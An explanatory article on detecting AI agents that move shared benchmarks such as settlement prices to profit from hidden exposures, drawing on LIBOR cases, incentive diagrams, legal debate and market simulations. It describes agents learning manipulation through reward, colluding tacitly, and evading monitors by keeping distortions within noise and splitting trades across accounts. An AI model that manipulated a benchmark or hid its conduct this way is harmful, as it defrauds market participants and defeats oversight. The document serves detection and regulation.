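# Detecting AI agents that move shared signals for a hidden gain elsewhere

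## How an agent can gain by moving a number that others rely on

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on behalf of a person or firm, its principal. Such agents place orders, post bids, send messages and make recommendations. An agent's direct output is whatever it visibly produces for its assigned task. Much of this output also feeds into numbers that outsiders rely on. For example, a day's orders go into a closing price, and a buyer's reviews go into a product's rating. An agent can do its assigned job acceptably and, in doing so, push one of these numbers in a direction that benefits its principal elsewhere.

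The conduct has three parts. The agent acts in one system, such as a market or a review site. Its action moves a shared signal, a number that combines many parties' actions and that other people rely on. The agent or its principal also has an exposure in another system, a stake that gains or loses a certain amount for each unit the signal moves. The distortion is the gap between the signal's actual value and the value it would have had if the agent had pursued only its assigned task. A monitor is the person, institution or program that tries to detect the conduct. It often has records from only one of the two systems, which makes detection harder because the action alone looks like clumsy work and the exposure alone looks like an ordinary investment.

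The classic shared signal is the settlement price, which determines what a financial contract pays. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, gives the example of a futures contract that pays its holder 50,000 times an index of US cattle prices averaged over seven days. Outside finance, a purchasing agent that leaves reviews can raise the rating of a supplier in which its principal owns shares. Some leaderboards rank AI models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and an agent that votes can raise the rank of a model whose maker its principal has backed. Price feeds pass market prices to automated contracts, which are programs that lend money or seize collateral according to the price they receive, so an agent can change what those programs do by trading in the source market.

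### Why these numbers attract manipulation

The temptation is greatest when a lot of money depends on a number that is cheap to move. In several commodity markets that Zhang examined, the volume of contracts tied to a benchmark was 3 to 50 times the volume of trade that produced the benchmark. Zhang illustrates the incentive with a human trader in natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel. She holds contracts on 10 million units of gas, then buys 2 million units of physical gas, which raises the benchmark from 3 dollars to 5. Her contracts gain 20 million dollars. She has no use for the gas she bought, but even if she overpaid by the full 2 dollars on every unit, she would lose only 4 million. Energy Transfer Partners, a pipeline company, did the reverse in 2005. It took contract positions linked to the Houston price, then sold large quantities of gas to push the price down. The US commodities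 regulator fined it 10 million dollars.

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) shows that moving a number very slightly can be profitable. The British Bankers' Association set it up in 1986 to measure what large banks would pay to borrow from one another. *LIBOR troubles* (Fernández Bariviera, Martín and colleagues, 2018) explains that it was based on the banks' own estimates, not actual transactions. An estimated 400 trillion dollars of contracts once referred to it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024), which marked its final publication that September. For the US dollar rate, sixteen banks each submitted a figure, and the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest and averaged the rest. A bank that changed its figure by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) could therefore move the average by at most an eighth of a basis point. In 2012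 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, fined Barclays 59.5 million pounds. Its *Final Notice* (2012) found that the bank's derivatives traders knew every day how a one-basis-point move would affect their positions. In March 2006 two of them asked for a low three-month rate, and one explained that about 80 billion was due to settle against it. The employee who submitted the rate replied that he would post 4.90, although he should be posting 4.91. On 80 billion dollars, one basis point of three-month interest is about 2 million dollars, so moving the average by an eighth of a basis point would be worth about 250,000. The gain can also be reputational. During the financial crisis, Barclays lowered its submissions to avoid press reports that it was struggling to borrow.

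Courts have since quashed most of the UK criminal convictions over LIBOR and its euro counterpart. The UK Supreme Court quashed two in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025) because the trial judges had treated the honesty of a submission as a matter of law, when it was a question of fact for the jury. It added that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Tom Hayes. The Court of Appeal quashed five more in October 2026 (AP, *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*) and the eighth of nine two days later (Fakti.bg, *London court overturns trader Christian Bitars conviction*). The Supreme Court reasoned that a bank could often have borrowed at any of several rates, and that a submitter could honestly choose among them. A monitor therefore has no single correct figure against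 which to check a shift of one basis point inside that range.

### A worked example

Suppose that an AI agent executes orders for an investment firm in a market whose closing average serves as a benchmark. In a different venue, the firm holds contracts that pay it $1 million for every point the benchmark rises. The agent can raise the closing average by buying more heavily near the close than its orders require. Moving the average by *d* points costs 1.25 million times *d*² dollars in trading losses. Moving it twice as far costs four times as much, because the agent must buy more units and pay a higher price for each. Zhang's model has a similar form, with contract payments that rise linearly and a quadratic cost of holding unwanted goods.

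In millions of dollars, the firm's net gain is

net gain = *d* − 1.25*d*²

The slope of the firm's profit is 1 − 2.5*d*, so profit rises with the distortion until *d* = 1/2.5 = 0.4, then falls because each further push costs more than it brings in. At 0.4 points, the contracts earn 400,000 dollars and the trading loss is 1.25 million × 0.16 = 200,000 dollars, so the firm keeps 200,000 dollars.

| Distortion (points) | Gain on contracts ($) | Trading loss ($) | Net ($) |
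|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 12,500 | 87,500 |
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.4 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.6 | 600,000 | 450,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.8 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 0 |

More generally, if a firm has an exposure of *E* per point and a distortion of *d* points costs *cd*², the most profitable distortion is *E*/(2*c*) and the net gain is *E*²/(4*c*). A firm with twice the exposure would distort the number twice as much and make four times the profit. Without penalties or fixed costs, some manipulation is profitable at any exposure, because a small enough distortion always earns more than it costs in trading. In this example, the first hundredth of a point earns 10,000 dollars and costs 125.

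The damage from a given exposure depends heavily on *c*, so the size of the contracts alone can mislead. When many other traders are ready to sell as the price rises, the agent has to buy a lot to move it. Zhang estimates that in the more competitive commodity markets, contract volume could be about ten times the underlying trade before manipulation distorted the benchmark substantially. For the London gold auction, he calculates that even if the bidders held contracts worth five to ten times the gold traded there, manipulation would add benchmark variance equal to only about 4 to 15 per cent of the normal variance in price changes between auctions. For the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility that draws on some thinly traded options, his model predicts that manipulation would contribute about 22 times as much variance as true changes in volatility. These figures are predictions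 from a model of profit-seeking traders, not measurements of how much manipulation took place.

The market's own monitor has records of an agent that bought near the close, paid too much and lost 200,000 dollars. If the agent handled 200 million dollars of orders that day, the loss is only 0.1 per cent of that and looks like a bad day's trading. A monitor that looks for traders who profit from suspicious orders would miss this agent, because it lost money in this market and the 400,000 dollars appear only in the other venue's accounts.

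Traders in the market are also unlikely to complain, because the agent's trading loss went to the people who sold to it. Its contract gain came from whoever held the opposite side of the contracts. In *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019) simulated a market of software traders that followed preset strategies and did not learn. They found that the manipulator did worse in the market but better overall, and that the other traders gained from its presence. In 2025, India's securities regulator alleged that the trading firm Jane Street had similarly taken trading losses while profiting on options, which the firm disputed.

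### Why one day's benchmark gives so little away

The benchmark in the example also moves when no one is manipulating it. Its daily noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, so if the noise follows a bell curve, the benchmark is within 2 points of its expected value on about two days in three. A distortion of 0.4 points is a fifth of one standard deviation.

A test's false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags, and its power is the share of guilty cases it flags. A monitor can usually raise power only by accepting a higher false-positive rate, since a lower threshold flags more cases of both kinds. Suppose the monitor runs a screen, a statistical test over routine data that picks out cases for investigation, and flags every day on which the benchmark closes more than 3.3 points above its expected value. Noise alone will push the benchmark past that threshold on about 5 per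 cent of innocent days. On days when the agent adds its 0.4 points, the screen flags about 7 per cent, so it barely distinguishes guilty days from innocent ones.

Detection is even harder because manipulation is rare. If the agent manipulates 10 days out of 1,000, the screen will flag about 50 ordinary days and probably one manipulated day or none. An investigator who checks every flagged day will spend nearly all of the effort on days flagged by chance. Better tests exist, and data from more days or from the agent's own orders can help, but any test still has to detect a small distortion in much larger noise.

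### What changes when the actor is an AI agent

A human trader could do everything described so far, and nearly all of the real cases involve human traders. An AI agent changes the economics in a few ways. Most importantly, it can arrive at the strategy without anyone having thought of it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. If the firm in the example trains its agent on total profit, the score includes the contract income, so extra buying near the close will raise it on average. The agent can gradually learn to produce a distortion of 0.4 points even if nobody has told it that the contracts exist. Learning agents in simulated markets have found manipulative strategies of this kind.

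Noise slows the process less than one might hope. The contracts pay 1 million dollars per point, so ordinary movements in the benchmark make the firm's daily result swing by about 2 million dollars, ten times the 200,000 dollars that the best distortion nets. Averaged over 400 days, the random error shrinks to about 100,000 dollars, and the advantage begins to show. A human experimenting at one close a day would need more than a year and a half to collect that much data. An agent could learn the same thing much sooner in a simulator, provided that the simulator reproduces how prices respond to its orders.

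This also removes a kind of evidence that regulators have relied on. Zhang notes that US authorities often build manipulation cases from traders' emails and telephone calls, and the Barclays case shows how explicit these could be. If an agent's strategy emerged from training, there may be no message in which anyone proposes it. There may still be logs, and some agents write out their reasoning, but a monitor cannot count on finding the purpose stated there.

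Speed also helps an agent during the operation. It can place and cancel orders, check how the benchmark responds and adjust the push within the averaging window, so it can stop close to 0.4 points instead of overshooting into the range where trading losses consume the profit. If the agent also divides its buying evenly among twenty accounts, the total cost stays the same but each account shows a loss of only 10,000 dollars. A monitor that examines accounts separately will then find what look like twenty small errors, unless it first discovers that one agent controls all the accounts.

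Many agents with different principals may run on the same model, or on models with similar training. If they have similar exposures, they may push a benchmark in the same direction at the same time without communicating. Their small distortions add up, but the usual signs of a conspiracy, such as calls, messages or a common employer, are absent. Agents built on one model may also trade alike because they read the same news in the same way, and not because of any exposure. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence of coordination among AI agents, and weaker than it would be among human traders who reached their decisions separately.

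## When influence on a signal counts as a hidden side objective

Influence on a signal counts as a side objective only if the principal's stake in that signal changes what the agent does. Almost every purchase moves a price slightly, and every vote shifts a ranking, so when an agent's principal has a stake in a benchmark, some of the agent's ordinary work will move that benchmark in the principal's favour by chance.

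### Four kinds of influence

An agent that buys a million units for a client and spreads the purchases over the day will raise the price slightly. This is incidental influence, and a monitor doesn't need to correct it, because a benchmark is supposed to register real demand.

Suppose the same agent buys everything in the last five minutes because its designers gave it no reason to spread the orders out. The benchmark might jump by half a point and hurt people whose contracts settle against it. The jump is a side effect, since the agent would have bought in the same way if nobody had used the closing price for anything. An exchange may well want to stop such careless trading, but the agent has no hidden side objective.

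An agent has a side objective when it influences a signal because doing so brings a gain elsewhere. In the worked example, the agent adds 0.4 points to the benchmark to benefit its firm's contracts, and it would have added nothing without them.

Collusion requires at least two agents whose choices depend on one another. Suppose two firms hold such contracts and each pays only for its own agent's buying. If the agents act separately, each adds 0.4 points whatever the other does, the benchmark rises by 0.8, and each firm nets 600,000 dollars. Both agents are manipulating the benchmark without colluding. If they coordinate, they do best by each adding 0.8 points, which raises the benchmark by 1.6 and nets each firm 800,000 dollars. Adding 0.8 points costs a firm as much as it earns from that increase, so neither agent has a reason to add that much unless doing so secures the other's help.

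Even then, the size of the push would not prove collusion, because a single firm with contracts worth 2 million dollars a point would also add 0.8 points for its own benefit. Fishman (2025) quotes a February 2025 speech in which Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that profit-maximising AI agents may converge on coordinated manipulation. Agents could converge on similar trades in either of the ways just described, and a monitor would need to know their exposures to tell which had happened.

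### Hidden from the operator, or by the operator

The operator is whoever configures and runs the agent, usually the principal. An objective can be hidden even from the operator. A firm that trains its agent on total profit, and checks only the total, may never learn that some of the money comes from pushing the benchmark. But it can find out from the training reward, the agent's orders and the contract accounts, and it can change the reward and retrain the agent.

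An operator may instead know about the strategy and hide the contracts from the exchange. The exchange then faces an opponent who decides which records to keep and can offer an innocent reason for each order. The agent may behave identically in both situations, adding 0.4 points at the close, so a monitor cannot use price data to tell them apart. Some operators fall between these cases because they suspect where the profit comes from but avoid looking.

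### What a causal diagram can establish

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a formal way to ask whether an agent stands to gain by controlling some variable. They use causal influence diagrams, which contain a node for the agent's decision, nodes for the things the decision may affect, and nodes for utility, the quantity the agent maximises. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. For the benchmark agent the diagram has two routes:

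buying → trading loss → utility

buying → benchmark → contract income → utility

They call this an instrumental control incentive, where "instrumental" means that the agent gains from controlling the variable as a means to something else. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Let *U* be the agent's utility under an optimal policy, and let *U*(*X*ᵈ) be its utility if it acts as before but the variable *X* alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, the expected values of *U* and *U*(*X*ᵈ) differ.

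In the benchmark example, the firm nets 200,000 dollars with the best push of 0.4 points. If the agent bought just as much and took the same trading loss, but the benchmark stayed where it would have been without the extra buying, the firm would lose 200,000 dollars. The agent gains the difference of 400,000 dollars through the benchmark, so the incentive exists.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to utility. A monitor can check for this path without knowing prices or quantities. If the diagram is correct and has no such path, the agent cannot gain by moving the signal.

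Finding a path proves much less than finding none. A diagram "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers consistent with its arrows would produce one, but the actual numbers may cancel out. The diagram also doesn't show how strong the incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A contract that pays one dollar a point has the same arrows as one that pays a million, though the best push under the one-dollar contract would be less than a millionth of a point. This criterion would make almost every investor a suspect. For example, a pension fund that buys shares moves an index and owns shares whose value rises with it.

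An incentive also doesn't prove that the agent acted on it. The definition concerns optimal policies, and real agents may not be optimal. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) say in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly and assumes the agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. An agent might never have tried buying near the close, or its designers might have forbidden it to.

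A more awkward problem is that an outside monitor cannot see the contracts, so it may not know to draw an arrow from the benchmark to the contract income. If its diagram leaves the contracts out, the monitor will clear a guilty agent.

### Removing the exposure

To get from incentive to conduct, one can split the agent's utility into two parts:

utility = task part + exposure part

The deletion test removes the exposure part and checks whether the agent would choose a different policy. In the example, a push of *d* points has a task part of −1.25*d*² and an exposure part of *d*, both in millions of dollars. The best push is 0.4 points with both parts and zero with the task part alone. The agent therefore has a side objective, and the 0.4-point difference is the distortion. Kleiman-Weiner and others used a similar idea earlier. As Everitt and colleagues describe it, their method deletes nodes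 from a diagram to find out which ones an agent intends to control.

In this simple form, the test wrongly flags hedgers. Suppose a firm has sold contracts that will lose it money if a price rises, and its agent buys the underlying goods to offset that risk. Without the contracts, the agent would have no reason to buy, so its policy would change. The test would therefore flag the agent, even though it was protecting the firm against price movements and did not need to cause them.

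The test can avoid this mistake by keeping the contracts but calculating their payoff from the benchmark as it would have stood without the agent's trades. A hedger still buys because it still faces the market's own movements, while a manipulator stops because its trades no longer affect what the contracts pay.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a similar construction to design agents. In its toy example, a person stands on a short path, and an ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and walk through. The redesigned agent computes its reward as if its actions did not affect the person's position, so it takes the long way round. It still uses the short path when the person is already out of the way. Everitt and colleagues propose the same kind of change for a system that recommends posts. They would reward the system for the clicks a user would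 have given with their original opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing those opinions.

Some practical points decide whether the deletion test gives the right answer:

- All the exposures have to go at once. Suppose a fixed push costs 200,000 dollars and two separate contracts each gain 300,000 from it. Removing either contract leaves the push profitable, so testing them one at a time would clear both.
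- Ties need care. If the task can be done equally well at noon or at the close, an exposure may tip the agent towards the close at no cost. An agent without the exposure might also have chosen the close, so a single comparison settles little. A test for unprofitable trading would miss this agent too, because it sacrifices nothing.
- A trained agent may need retraining. If its policy is fixed after training, removing the contracts from the firm's books changes nothing that the agent does. The tester has to train a second agent on the task reward alone, and preferably several of each kind, because separate training runs can produce different policies.

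An agent with a fixed policy can also keep distorting a benchmark after the incentive to do so is gone. For example, an agent that learned to buy near the close while the firm held contracts may continue after they expire. Only a test that examines the training reward will then show why.

The hardest part of the split is deciding what belongs to the task. If a firm tells its agent to maximise the firm's profit, the firm can claim that the contracts were always part of the job. The monitor therefore needs a description of the task that is independent of the reward, such as the client's mandate or the role the firm declared to the exchange. Two monitors with different descriptions may reach different conclusions about the same agent.

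### Intention without a state of mind

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by the reason for an action. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be at least as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In the simplest example, a woman waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow, she would no longer want to water them.

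The full definition compares the agent's actual policy with an alternative, under which the relevant outcome is held at the value it takes under the actual policy. If the alternative then yields at least as much expected utility, the outcome was a reason for the original choice. The benchmark agent meets this condition. It nets 200,000 dollars by buying extra to raise the benchmark by 0.4 points, but it would earn 400,000 without the extra buying if that rise were guaranteed. It does not intend its trading loss, because a guaranteed loss would give it no reason to stop the extra buying.

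Ward and colleagues also require that the set of fixed outcomes contain nothing superfluous, to exclude side effects. In their example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. He intended to collect the money, which lawyers call direct intent. He foresaw the damage to the car but did not intend it in this sense, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. Some legal tests also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that a person knows are almost certain. The damage to the car would count under such a test.

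The definition also limits intention to circumstances in which the agent causes the outcome. Suppose a contract pays only if the benchmark closes above 100. An agent that buys has not intentionally caused the payout if the benchmark would have closed at 103 anyway. But if it would have closed at 99.8, buying that raises it by 0.4 points causes the payout and can count as intentional.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. This is the same path described in *Agent Incentives*, and it does not establish intention on its own.

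The intention test and the deletion test usually agree about manipulation. The deletion test changes what the agent is rewarded for, while the intention test keeps the reward the same and guarantees the outcome. They disagree when moving the signal is the assigned task. An agent that buys a currency for a central bank to support its price intends the price to rise, but it has no side objective. A monitor can use the intention test to show that the agent wanted to move the signal, but still needs the deletion test to show that the motive came from outside the task.

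Nobody can read an agent's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also offer a version based on behaviour, which tests whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better. In one of their cases, experimenters had trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they placed the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

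A trading agent could resemble the agent that ignored the coin. If training has left it with a fixed habit of buying late, it will keep buying even when the benchmark is certain to rise. The behavioural test will then not detect an intention, even though the agent acquired the habit because it was once profitable.

Language models raise a different difficulty, because the wording of a test can itself change their behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More probably, the added words made it clearer what the text was, or made the model more cautious. The same problem can arise when a monitor tells an agent that the benchmark will settle at 104 whatever the agent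 does. If the agent then stops trying to move the benchmark, the cause may be the guarantee or the hint that someone is watching.

### Four cases

The table applies the tests to agents that a monitor could easily mistake for one another. Its deletion column uses the version of the deletion test that removes only the agent's influence on the payoff.

| Case | Path through the signal to the agent's utility | Fails the deletion test | Intends the movement |
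|---|---|---|---|
| Index arbitrageur who is fully hedged | Yes | No | No |
| Agent rewarded on firm-wide profit, never told to manipulate | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it responds to changes |
| Agent with an exposure that acts as it would without one | Yes | No | No |
| Agent that unknowingly enriches its principal | No | No | No |

An index arbitrageur profits when the prices of a share index and a futures contract on it diverge. Suppose the shares cost 5,000 and the future sells for 5,010, leaving aside interest and dividends. The arbitrageur buys the shares, sells the future, and waits for both to settle at the same price. If the index ends at 5,100, the arbitrageur gains 100 on the shares and loses 90 on the future. If the index ends at 4,900, the arbitrageur loses 100 on the shares and gains 110 on the future. The profit is 10 either way, so the arbitrageur has nothing to gain from moving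 the index, even though the diagram shows a path through the index to both payoffs.

This trading is innocent only while the arbitrageur's shares and futures match. An arbitrageur that has already sold half its shares before settlement still has to settle the full amount on the future. For each point its remaining sales push the index down, it gains a point on the future and loses only half a point on the shares. Before clearing a trader as hedged, a monitor should therefore check that the two positions match at the moment the signal is calculated.

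The agent rewarded on firm-wide profit has the clearest side objective of the four. Retraining it on the quality of its assigned trades alone removes the extra 0.4 points. Its operator may truthfully say that nobody told the agent to manipulate, but that does not affect the test result, because the incentive to manipulate came from the reward.

The next agent has the same exposure but does not try to move the benchmark. This would be odd for an optimal profit-maximiser, since a small enough push is always profitable. The likely explanations are that its reward excludes the contracts in practice, that a rule prevents it from pushing, or that it has not found the strategy. It may still trade near the close on a client's orders and so earn its firm money on the contracts. If it would have made the same trades without the contracts, there is no distortion in the sense used here. A monitor that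 saw only the exposure and the profit would very likely flag it for distortion.

A trading agent that unknowingly enriches its principal has no exposure to that gain in its own utility. Ward and colleagues discuss a man who plans to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. He caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it by that accident because he did not know who the pedestrian was. The trading agent is even further from intending the result, because it neither knows about the gain nor wants it.

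An agent's principal may have a hidden side objective even when the agent does not. If a firm tries ten execution agents and keeps the one with which the firm as a whole makes the most money, it has selected for the contract income, even though none of the agents was trained on it. We then apply the deletion test to the firm's decision by asking whether it would have kept the same agent, and sent it the same orders, without the contracts.

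### The legal dispute over intent

A court faces the same problem with higher stakes. Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, argue that legal tests based on intent fail for strategies that agents learn. The argument needs four premises:

1. The trades that move a benchmark can look like lawful trades, so the law relies on the trader's intent to tell manipulation apart.
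2. The law looks for that intent in a person, and an AI agent is not one.
3. An agent can learn to manipulate while pursuing an ordinary goal such as profit, without anyone having designed the strategy.
4. The people who trained and deployed it may neither have wanted the manipulation nor have known of it.

If all four hold, an agent can do the same damage as a manipulative human trader and leave nobody who meets the legal test.

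The first premise describes much of US law, though the law is unclear. The traditional manipulation offence in US commodities law requires a specific intent to create an artificial price. In securities law, *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox and Glosten, 2018) found federal appeals courts sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation. Hall (2026) supports the second premise, observing that securities laws often assume an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control of what followed. For the third, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) reports that a learning agent with outside holdings manipulated a simulated benchmark to its own advantage.

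The second premise is open to challenge. Courts already hold companies responsible for what employees intend, and a legislature could also hold them responsible for what their AI agents intend, using Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. A court cannot question a trained policy about its beliefs, but an expert could retrain it without the exposure and report what changed. The expert would need access to the agent and its training set-up, and the court would still have to choose a description of the task.

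The fourth premise looks the least likely to hold over time. The first firm whose agent learns to push a benchmark may not have expected it. Once such results are public, a firm will find it harder to plead ignorance if it rewards an agent on total profit, lets it trade in a market that sets the payoff of its own contracts, and never checks the result. That could be enough for liability under a rule that covers recklessness, but not under one that requires a purpose to move the price, where the gap that Barr and his co-authors describe would remain.

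A rule that ignored intent and prohibited moving a benchmark at a loss while holding a stake that profits would apply to legitimate traders as well as manipulators. For example, an index fund buys at the close because its investors compare it with closing prices. Its buying can push the close up, so that it pays too much for those shares while other shares it owns gain from the rise.

Such a rule could make manipulation easier. If it frightened honest traders away from the close, fewer people would be ready to sell to a manipulator, and moving the price would become cheaper. In the worked example, halving that cost would double the most profitable push to 0.8 points and the net gain to 400,000 dollars. The objection is strong against a rule based only on trades and prices, but weaker if the trader can explain them.

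Donald, a law professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, proposes a middle course in which the law would presume manipulative intent from behaviour shown to indicate it with very high probability. That standard is hard to meet because manipulation is rare. At the earlier rate of 10 manipulated days in 1,000, if a pattern appeared on half of those days and on only 1 per cent of innocent ones, about two-thirds of the days with the pattern would still be innocent. The pattern would have to be much rarer among honest traders, or the presumption would have to rest partly on the exposure.

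The EU's Market Abuse Regulation already puts part of the burden of proof on the trader. It covers trades that secure a price at an artificial level, unless the trader shows legitimate reasons and conformity with an accepted market practice. An operator could try to show such reasons by retraining its agent without the exposure and showing that it trades the same way. The regulator would not have to prove intent, and firms would have a reason to run the test before deployment. This would do little about agents that regulators don't notice. In *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime*, Azzutti calls for new liability rules for AI manipulation, but also for more central supervision and for "bounty-hunters" to help with enforcement.

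## Experiments in which agents did this, and what their outputs showed

Shearer and colleagues simulated benchmark manipulation in 2019 and knew of little or no earlier work that had done so. Their simulation has all the parts of the conduct: a market, a benchmark computed from its trades, and a trader who has a stake outside the market in that benchmark.

### A trader with an outside holding

Eleven software traders deal in one security through an order book, an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell. A new order trades at once if it matches a standing one and otherwise waits in the book. The security's underlying value starts at 100,000 and tends to drift back there after random shocks. Each trader arrives about 50 times in a run of 10,000 time steps. On each arrival, it cancels any order it still has in the book and posts a new one to buy or sell a single unit.

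Ten of the eleven are background traders with no stake in the benchmark. Each has private reasons to want the security, so two traders who agree on its underlying value may still be willing to pay different prices. Background traders try to profit by bidding up to 1,000 below their own valuation or asking up to 1,000 above it. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price over the run, which here is the mean price of all trades because every trade is for one unit.

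The eleventh trader is the manipulator, and its score is

score = trading profit + *h* × benchmark

where *h*, its outside holding, is either 40 or −40. With a holding of 40, it gains 40 for every point the benchmark rises, so it adds a fixed amount to every price it would otherwise have offered. With −40, it subtracts the same amount. The researchers let it choose among 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000. They then looked for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no trader would do better by switching alone, and ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination they sampled. They repeated the search in three markets that differed in volatility and in how accurately traders could observe the underlying value.

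In every setting they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator chose an offset of 2,500. When it wanted the benchmark to rise, it was willing to pay 1,500 to 2,500 more than it thought a unit was worth. If it bought ten units, the most a trader could hold, at 2,500 above its valuation, it would lose 25,000. A rise of 625 points in the benchmark, only about 0.6 per cent of the average price, would cover that loss. The manipulator did not choose the largest offset available, as one would expect if the cost of moving the benchmark grows faster than the gain.

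The background traders gained part of what the manipulator lost on its trades, but the combined trading gains of all eleven traders fell. The manipulator paid too much or sold too cheaply, which led others to take positions they would not otherwise have wanted. As a result, fewer units ended up with the traders who valued them most.

The researchers wrote this manipulator's rule and let it choose only the size of the push. In 2022, Shearer and Rauterberg added agents that learned their own strategies through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network picks the actions. These agents also gave up trading profit for a larger gain on the benchmark.

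The result depends on the score including the outside holding. If *h* is zero, the score is only trading profit, which manipulation reduced. A manipulator choosing among the same five offsets would then have scored higher by leaving the benchmark alone, so the 2019 trader fails the deletion test. Running the same test on the trained agents would require retraining them without the holding.

The market was also unusually easy to move. One of the eleven traders placed about 9 per cent of all orders, a large share for a busy market. The background traders estimated the underlying value from their own observations, not from prices, so a distorted price could not mislead them. In a real market, traders who learn from prices might follow the distorted price and push it further, or suspect it and sell.

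### How much of the strategy the agent has to find

Experiments differ in how much of the manipulation the designers supply. Martínez-Miranda and others (2016) defined the manipulative actions in advance, and a learning agent learned when they were profitable. Mizuta (2020) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the best-scoring strategies, in an artificial market with trend-following traders. The algorithm arrived at a pump-and-dump, in which a trader drives a price up and then sells.

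Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, gave their AI agent less help and limited its inputs to the time, the price and its current holding. The agent trades one asset over 21 steps and must begin and end with none of it, so it cannot profit simply by holding an asset that rises. It has no other position that gains or loses with the price.

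The opportunity comes from the way trades move the price. A trade of *v* units shifts it permanently by

0.0001 × *v*^0.1

up for a purchase and down for a sale. A purchase of ten units therefore moves the price only 1.26 times as far as a purchase of one. Ten separate purchases of one unit raise the price about eight times as far as a single sale of ten units lowers it. A trader can buy in small pieces, each of which pushes the price up, and then sell in a block. Each trade also carries a temporary cost that grows with the square of its size, which limits how large the block can profitably be.

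The researchers compared the learning agent with four other methods of finding such a strategy. In two of them, the trader knew exactly how the market worked. One allowed only a single buying speed and a single selling speed, while the other let the trader vary its speed at every step. In the remaining two, the trader knew the right formula but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 past orders. The learning agent trained for 500 episodes. The researchers tested each learned strategy on 1,000 new simulations, and repeated the whole procedure 100 times for the methods that relied on estimates.

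The table gives the average gain in ten-thousandths of a unit of money. Each *p*-value shown is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average were zero.

| Method | High volatility (0.0168) | Medium (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known market, two speeds | 32 (*p* = 0.48) | 14 (*p* = 0.07) | 13 (*p* = 0.01) |
| Known market, any speeds | 48 (*p* = 0.58) | 25 (*p* = 0.11) | 23 (*p* = 0.02) |
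| Estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning agent | 11 (*p* = 0.40) | 5 (*p* = 0.01) | 5 (*p* = 0.001) |

At high volatility, no method produced a statistically significant gain, even with full knowledge of the market. This was the most realistic setting, since it was based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The other two volatility levels were less than a fifth as high.

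At medium volatility, the learning agent made a small, steady profit, while the estimating trader made large losses with the same amount of data because its estimates were so uncertain. For example, the true exponent in the formula is 0.1, but at high volatility the estimate from 500 orders was 0.99, with a standard error of 1.88. With ten times as much data, the estimating trader still did worse than the agent at medium volatility, but it did better at low volatility, where its estimates were good.

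The failure at high volatility does not mean that the opportunity disappeared, because in this model the expected gain from a fixed plan does not depend on volatility. Higher volatility widens the spread of results around that gain. If the true gain of the two-speed plan is the 0.0013 measured at low volatility, a trader with the right plan would have trouble telling that it worked at high volatility, since it would take about 50,000 test runs, rather than 1,000, before the gain was twice its random error.

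An outside exposure can make it much easier for an agent to learn that manipulation is profitable. In the earlier worked example, a firm with an exposure of *E* nets *E*²/(4*c*) from its best push, while benchmark noise with a standard deviation of *σ* gives its result a standard deviation of *Eσ*. The ratio of gain to noise is therefore *E*/(4*cσ*), or 0.1 in the example. Doubling the exposure doubles the ratio and reduces the data needed from 400 days to 100. At low volatility, the learning agent of Tsaknaki and colleagues also had a ratio of about 0.1, and 500 episodes were enough. Their result at high volatility is therefore only limited reassurance about firms with large contracts.

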